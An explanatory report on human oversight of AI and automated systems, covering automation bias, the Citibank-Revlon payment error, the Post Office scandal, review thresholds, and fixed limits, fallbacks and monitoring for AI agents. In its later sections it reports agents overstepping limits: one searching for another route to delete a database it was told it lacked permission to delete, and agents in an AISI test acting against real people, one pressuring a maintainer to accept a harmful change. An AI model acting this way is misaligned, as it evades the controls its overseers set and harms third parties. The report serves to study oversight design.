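Practice without the AI is meant to preserve the skill that people need when the AI fails. Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, shows what can happen without that skill. Ice made the aircraft's speed readings inconsistent, the autopilot switched off, and the crew then made choices that stalled the plane. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the concern after the crash that automation had made pilots too dependent, but it also blames the confusing number of alerts.

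There is little evidence on how much practice is enough. One working day a month without the AI would take up about 5% of a clerk's time. If people do the job worse than the AI, they should practise on old cases with known answers, so that their mistakes don't reach customers. The results also show whether the clerks could take over if the AI stopped working.

### What the Army and Navy taught their operators

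The US military's experience with two older missile defence systems suggests how much an organisation's habits affect its operators. Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS. Both systems track incoming aircraft and missiles and can fire without a human decision.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Critics said that crew training relied on rote drills instead of exercising judgement, and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews more reason to trust it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. During some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person gave the confirmation it needed to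 engage.

The Navy prepared its crews to doubt AEGIS. Several qualified sailors helped to identify each aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from enemy might be faulty. But in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes had made the opposite mistake to the one the Patriot crews made. AEGIS correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

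These cases suggest that an organisation can push people towards accepting or rejecting too much without changing the technology. They don't show which approach was safer, because the incidents happened 15 years apart, in different kinds of combat, and nobody knows how many errors each service's crews caught. A bank that praises clerks for speed is training them to accept too much, and one that circulates every AI mistake by email may be training them to reject too much. A bank could check whether it had gone too far in either direction by measuring both missed errors and false alarms.

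### Why three approvers missed Citibank's error

Adding another approver is a common response to a missed error, but an error can get past several people. In 2020, Citibank accidentally sent about $894 million to Revlon's lenders even though three people handled the payment. Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake* explains that under the bank's "six-eye" procedure, a "maker" entered the payment, a "checker" verified it and an "approver" did a final review.

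The bank wanted to send the lenders interest and keep the loan principal in an internal account. Its software, Flexcube, sent any payment outside the bank unless someone overrode that default. Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough* describes how staff failed to override it properly for the principal. The trial court found that all three people believed one setting would keep the principal in the bank, when the software required three settings.

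If three people each miss 30% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 2.7% of errors will be missed by all three. At Citibank, the misses were related because each person had the same mistaken idea of what the entry would do. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have approved it too.

A second approver is more useful when they answer a different question from the first, using different evidence. One person could check the settings, while another, who hasn't seen them, compares the total about to leave the bank with the total it owes that day. In this case, the bank owed $7.8 million and was about to send more than 100 times as much. Comparing the totals requires no knowledge of Flexcube, and an automatic limit could serve the same purpose.

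Citibank discovered its error within a day but took more than two years to correct it. In September 2022 the appeals court threw out the ruling that had let the lenders keep the money, because Revlon's debt wasn't yet due and the circumstances should have alerted the lenders to a mistake, according to Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. gives Citi win in $500M Revlon wire transfer fight* (2022). The bank settled with all ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

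### Detection without authority at the Post Office

In Britain's Post Office scandal, the subpostmasters who ran local branches could see that something was wrong but couldn't make the organisation accept it. Faults in their accounting system, Horizon, which wasn't AI, made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office treated the apparent shortfalls as evidence against the subpostmasters. Kahn and colleagues put the number of wrongful prosecutions at 736.

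The public inquiry published the first volume of its final report, on compensation and the human impact, in July 2025. It concluded that Post Office bosses should have known that Horizon was faulty but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025). The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, admitted on the same day that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025). The inquiry's remaining subjects include what senior executives knew and when (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Volume 1 Rapid Read*, 2025), but the rest of the report was delayed again in 2026 (Post Office Scandal, *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*).

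Subpostmasters lacked the power to stop the process while somebody investigated the software, so more training or better displays wouldn't have solved this. The EDPS adopts real freedom to override as one of its conditions for oversight, and Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm creates only an illusion of control.

A payments clerk should be able to hold a payment without a manager's permission, and the hold should stay in place until somebody has checked the source. If the clerk and the system's owner disagree, a person who didn't buy or build the system should decide. The employer also has to accept some mistaken holds. If clerks wrongly hold 1% of 10,000 payments, 100 payments to suppliers will be delayed. But if the employer punishes clerks for those delays, they will soon make fewer holds, including correct ones.

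Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies also test this part of the process by planting flawed proposals from AI agents and counting how many the responsible people overrule. They also suggest timing each stage of the response. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, an automatic monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started to review it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. A test that ended when someone noticed the problem would have counted this response as a quick success.

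### Deciding which items to review

Few organisations can afford a careful review of everything. A simple rule is to review an item when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review:

expected saving = chance of an error × loss if it escapes × catch rate

Suppose 0.2% of payments are wrong, a missed error costs the full invoice amount, and the checker catches 70% of errors. Reviewing a $5,000 invoice then saves $7 on average. If a review costs $1, it is worthwhile for invoices above about $714. A lower catch rate raises that threshold, so a company that overestimates its checkers' catch rate will review too many small payments.

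This rule treats every payment as equally likely to be wrong. A company can do better if the AI gives some sign of which outputs are doubtful. In the hospital-records study mentioned earlier, Chatrath and colleagues used the confidence that each AI agent stated in its answer. Their method, called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), sends answers below a chosen confidence level to a person and accepts the rest. The share of cases that end up right is:

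reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy after review

For the agent built on Claude Sonnet 5, the rule accepted 70.4% of answers, of which about 84% were right. It sent the other 29.6% to a reviewer. The researchers assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, which gives an overall reliability of 85.6%.

They chose the confidence level on 375 cases and then tested it on another 375, because a rule tuned on one set of cases usually looks better there than it will on new ones. To qualify, an arrangement had to show with 95% confidence that its reliability was at least 76%. Three of the 16 agents show how the results could differ:

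| Agent's model | Accuracy alone | Share reviewed | Estimated reliability | Reviewer accuracy needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | No level was enough |

GLM-5.2 was the most accurate of the three on its own and needed the least review, but it failed the test because its estimate was barely above the target and the difference could have been due to chance. Even perfect reviewers couldn't have made it pass, since they would have seen only about one case in nine.

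Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 because its stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Across the 16 agents, this ability was almost unrelated to accuracy. Some Gemini models gave a confidence of 100% in up to 73% of cases, which does little to help a reviewer decide which cases to check. Gemini 3.1 Pro could reach the target only if people reviewed every case.

The 90% figure for reviewers is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody measured it. It is the share of reviewed answers that end up right, which differs from the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose half the answers sent for review are wrong, and reviewers correct 70% of those but spoil 5% of the right ones. Then 82.5% end up right, which would be enough for either Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.4. If only 75% ended up right, that would be enough for Sonnet 5 but not for GPT-5.4. A hospital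 could measure its own reviewers' accuracy by adding cases with known answers to the ones they review.

Reviewers' accuracy also limits the reliability of the whole system. When reviewers were 90% accurate, no confidence level could raise reliability above 90%. To reach 85%, people had to review more than 90% of each agent's cases. A company that wants 99% would have to improve its reviewers or the AI, because sending more cases to the same people wouldn't be enough.

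Under any such rule, nobody sees the AI's confident mistakes. In the Sonnet 5 arrangement, about 16% of the accepted answers were wrong. An organisation should therefore also review a random sample of the items it would otherwise accept unchecked. At that rate, a careful reviewer should find about 32 errors in a sample of 200 accepted answers. If the number rises to 50 the next month, the system has probably got worse or the cases have changed, and the organisation needs to choose the confidence level again.

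## Limits and fallbacks that work when nobody notices the error

Even a well-designed review misses some errors, so a process also needs safeguards that don't depend on anyone noticing them. For example, the company's bank could block any payment above a set amount, whatever the software prepared and the clerk approved. Each safeguard of this kind stops some errors and lets others through:

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it can't stop |
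|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounds on outputs | Values outside the permitted range | Wrong values inside the range |
| Separate safety system | Dangers that its own sensors measure | Dangers it doesn't measure |
| Least-privilege access | Actions the AI has no permission to take | Wrong use of permitted actions |
| One-way data flow | Commands from the AI to the equipment | Bad advice that a person carries out |
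| Delays and reversible actions | Errors that come to light in time | Errors found too late, and harm nobody can undo |
| Staged rollout | Common faults in a new version | Rare faults |
| Automatic return to older methods | Failures that cross a measurable threshold | Failures that look normal |

### Fixed bounds on outputs

Suppose the company blocks every payment above $10,000 until a manager releases it. This would stop the $1,840 invoice that became $18,400, but not one that became $8,140, or a correct amount sent to the wrong supplier. A separate limit for each supplier would catch more errors. If this supplier has never billed more than $2,500, a $5,000 limit would also stop the $8,140 payment, though it would delay payment for the supplier's first large order too.

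A limit on each payment doesn't limit the number of wrong payments. A fault that adds $3,000 to each of 500 small invoices could stay under the $5,000 limit every time and cost $1.5 million. The company therefore needs a limit on the day's total as well.

The limit also has to be enforced outside the AI. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, explains that developers can tell a language model to respect a boundary, but an attacker's hidden instructions can override theirs. AWS recommends fixed controls around the agent that inspect each action, including details such as the amount of a payment.

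In December 2026 AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that works this way. It denies an agent access to every tool and network destination by default, then checks each attempted action against rules that the agent can't change, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026). A language model drafts the rules from the company's own documents, and people approve them. The service uses mathematical logic to find conflicting rules and to find routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach. It can't detect that $5,000 was the wrong limit. A mistake in a rule can also do more damage than a mistake in a single review, because the rule applies to every payment.

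### Separate safety systems

A limit inside the payments software may fail along with the software. A separate safety system has its own sensor, logic and way of stopping the equipment, and the AI can't alter any of them. A boiler's relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whether an AI system, an operator or an intruder caused it. But the valve does nothing about a leak of poisonous gas at normal pressure. A safety system that shares a faulty sensor with the AI will miss the same problems as the AI, much as two checkers who rely on the same outdated supplier list will miss the same errors.

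Safety systems seldom have to act, so they can break without anyone noticing. If somebody tests the system regularly and repairs it at once, the share of time it spends broken is roughly

failures per year × years between tests / 2

Suppose a shut-off valve breaks once in ten years on average. It is out of order about 5% of the time if it is tested yearly, and about 0.4% if it is tested monthly. If the AI makes ten dangerous errors a year that only the valve can stop, one gets through about every two years with yearly tests and about every 24 years with monthly ones.

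### Limited access and one-way data

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An agent that reads invoices doesn't need permission to change suppliers' bank details. AWS advises designers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. Least privilege therefore won't prevent an agent that is allowed to schedule payments from scheduling a wrong one.

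Permissions also have to cover every route to the same result. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, described an agent that was assigned to upgrade a database and fixated on deleting and recreating it. Telling the agent it lacked permission to delete the database only made it look for another way, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. Brandwine got much better results by also explaining that deletion would disrupt the live service. Such an explanation is still only an instruction, so it can supplement a permission limit but not replace it.

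CISA's joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), recommends logging an AI's decisions under a different identity from those of people and other machines. Amazon does this too, so its logs record that an agent acted on a person's behalf, not that the person acted. Once somebody finds an error, the company can list everything else the agent did, although the separate identity doesn't prevent the error. AWS adds that agents must not be able to change the logs, just as companies don't let employees edit their own audit records.

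For physical equipment, CISA and its partner agencies prefer that the AI have no lasting connection into the plant. Where data have to cross into the business network, they recommend one-way transfers through a holding area that the company audits. The AI then can't send a command to a pump, but its advice still has to reach the plant to be useful. If an operator reads the advice on an office screen and types it into the controls, a wrong value can still get in. One-way transfers also don't protect the data that leave the plant.

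### Delays, reversible actions and staged rollout

Citibank discovered its mistaken $894 million Revlon payment the day after sending it. A two-day hold would have let the bank cancel the payment, but staff would have had to prepare the interest payment two days earlier to make it on time. A delay helps only if something exposes the error before the hold ends, such as a comparison of the day's totals. Some actions, such as isolating a fault on the power grid, can't be delayed.

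Reversible actions limit the harm from errors that people find afterwards. If the payments software keeps a supplier's old bank details, a clerk can restore them in seconds. If the agent deletes a database but can't reach the backup, the result is an outage of perhaps a few hours. Payments are only partly reversible (Citibank recovered less than half of the money with its recall notices), and nobody can reverse a leak of patients' records.

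Staged rollout limits how many people a new fault can affect. The agencies advise operators to test an AI system on dedicated equipment first, then on a more realistic copy that includes real hardware, and only then in the working plant. A payments company with 10,000 invoices could give a new version 1% of them and compare the results with known answers. If the new version misreads 5% of invoices, it will make about five errors in the trial instead of 500 across all the invoices, and the trial has an over 99% chance of containing at least one error. But a fault that affects one invoice in 10,000 would appear in only about 1% of such trials.

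### Returning to conventional automation or manual control

The agencies also want operators to set thresholds at which a plant stops using the AI and returns to a system without it. Suppose a plant measures the result of each AI recommendation and counts it as wrong if it misses the target by more than a set margin. The AI is normally wrong 5% of the time, but a fault raises this to 30%. The plant looks at 20 recommendations at a time:

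| Plant stops using the AI after | Chance of stopping needlessly | Chance of stopping when the fault is present |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more wrong out of 20 | 7.5% | 96% |
| 5 or more wrong out of 20 | 0.3% | 76% |

The lower threshold makes sense if the older method works nearly as well as the AI, because an unnecessary stop then does little harm. If the older method is much worse, staff will be tempted to switch off a safeguard that keeps interrupting them.

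An automatic fallback works only where something measures the results soon enough to trigger it. A plant can measure a temperature within minutes, but a bank may not learn for years that it should have granted a loan it refused. Older equipment kept as a fallback also has to be in working order, and manual operation needs people who still practise it.

### A water-treatment example

This example uses an imaginary water treatment plant, with invented doses and simplified chemistry. The plant adds chlorine to 10 million litres of water a day. Impurities use up some of the chlorine, and the rest stays in the water to kill germs on the way to customers. On an ordinary day the impurities use up 1.2 milligrams per litre, so a dose of 2.0 leaves the target of 0.8. An AI system recommends the dose, and an operator approves it.

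A controller that the AI can't alter rejects any chlorine dose above 4 milligrams per litre. Further along the pipe, a sensor whose readings the AI doesn't use measures the remaining chlorine. If the reading stays below 0.3 or above 1.5 for five minutes, the plant stops using the AI's dose, and a conventional controller adjusts the chlorine until the reading returns to 0.8. If that fails, an operator sets the pump by hand and tests water samples.

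Now suppose that the operator has stopped paying attention and approves everything:

| What goes wrong | Approved dose | Chlorine left | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI misplaces a decimal point | 20 | None of this dose enters the water | The controller rejects it |
| The AI makes a large error | 3.5 | 2.3 | The sensor triggers conventional control |
| The AI makes a small error | 2.4 | 1.2 | Nothing stops it |
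| A storm adds impurities, and the AI doesn't adjust | 2.0 | 0 | The sensor triggers conventional control |
| The AI makes a large error, and the sensor is stuck at 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.3 | Nothing stops it until somebody tests a sample |

When the controller rejects the dose of 20, it keeps the last dose it accepted, because cutting the dose to the maximum of 4 would still leave 2.8 milligrams per litre in the water, three and a half times the target. The limit also has to apply to the dose per litre, not just to the speed of the pump. A pump that adds 4 milligrams per litre at full flow adds 8 if it keeps running at the same speed when the flow drops by half.

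The sensor detects the dose of 3.5 after a delay. If the water takes 20 minutes to reach the sensor and the reading must stay high for another five, about 174,000 litres get too much chlorine. A storage tank after the sensor would give operators time to dilute this water before anyone drinks it.

The dose of 2.4 is wrong but falls inside both permitted ranges, and it wastes 4 kilograms of chlorine a day, perhaps for months. A narrower range would catch it but would also trigger the conventional controller more often when nothing is wrong. The plant has to choose ranges narrow enough that the errors they let through do little harm.

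In the storm, impurities use up 2.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre, so the AI's ordinary-looking dose leaves none. The conventional controller raises the dose to 2.8 milligrams per litre. If the plant's fallback were a fixed dose of 2.0, switching off the AI would still leave no chlorine. The alarm and the conventional controller both rely on the independent sensor, so a stuck sensor disables both. If staff test the water by hand every eight hours, the last error in the table could continue for that long. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors, including their own senses.

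In a much worse storm, impurities might use up 4.0 milligrams per litre. The right dose would then be 4.8, which is above the hard limit, and somebody would have to decide whether to shut off the water or authorise an exception.

### Amazon's argument against repeated approval

Amazon's security leaders argue that companies rely too heavily on people to approve what AI agents do. In an interview that The Next Web reported in June 2026, Brandwine said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them with emergency-room nurses who develop alarm fatigue. He calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and it becomes normal practice.

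AWS makes the same argument in its principles, which summarise its reply to a US government request for advice on securing AI agents. It warns that if every action needs approval, approval becomes "reflexive rather than deliberate", and the blame shifts to reviewers who never had a fair chance. AWS would still have a person decide on high-consequence actions, such as financial transactions or changes to important data, but would rely on fixed limits for routine ones.

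The published remarks don't include a measurement of how often reviewers catch errors, but the decline Brandwine describes fits the experiments on vigilance and rare errors. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) points out that Amazon has a commercial interest in the argument, because it sells services for running AI agents and human approval slows those agents down. Hembree accepts that Brandwine may still be right.

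After a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site in early 2026, an executive told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in its most critical systems, according to internal documents described in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements and says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, it says, an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer served as a human check but didn't catch the error. Another approver who trusted the same wiki might have missed it too, but a staged rollout could have limited the damage even if everyone believed the advice.

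Reviewers can judge each request more carefully when they have fewer to approve. In an earlier example, an agent made 200 requests a day, so a reviewer with 100 minutes had 30 seconds for each. If fixed rules settle 180 of those requests, the reviewer has five minutes for each of the other 20. The company can also cap how much work its agents submit. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only about 2.6 years, while a cap stops the growth in volume. The paper proposes caps for institutions such as patent offices, which can't control how much people send them. A company that runs its own agents can impose a cap more easily, although some work will then have to wait.

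Making approval slower can lead teams to skip it. An AWS report based on interviews with 154 executives found that some teams stop asking for permission when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it (described in Markovic, 2026, *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*). The report advises companies to start with human approval and give an agent more freedom as it proves reliable, like a new employee on probation.

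AWS suggests recording what an agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened, then using those records to decide when the agent needs less human approval. If Brandwine is right, agreement between the first two is weak evidence, because a reviewer who approves everything always agrees with the agent. The record of what happened is more useful but misses undiscovered errors, so before reducing human approval, a company should plant errors and measure how many its reviewers catch.

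### What fixed limits can't judge

The main objection to Amazon's argument is that a fixed limit can't judge context. A $50,000 invoice from a supplier that usually bills $2,000 may be misread, fraudulent or for emergency repairs after a flood. A rule can hold the payment, but somebody has to find out which it is. CISA and its partners give this as a reason to keep operators involved, since operators know the circumstances. AWS itself recommends fixed checks for conditions that a company can express as a rule, and acknowledges in its security principles that agents may miss ambiguities that are obvious to people.

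An incident in July 2026 supports both sides. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which had internet access and were running with some safety filters switched off, when several of them took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project and tried to pressure the person in charge into accepting it, but that person refused. AISI's *Incident Report* found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

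AISI responded with tighter controls on internet access and with monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. In October, AISI (2026) added that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. AISI can enforce this requirement inside its own systems. A public software project can run automatic tests and delay releases, but it exists partly to accept contributions from strangers, so somebody still has to judge whether a contribution is harmful.
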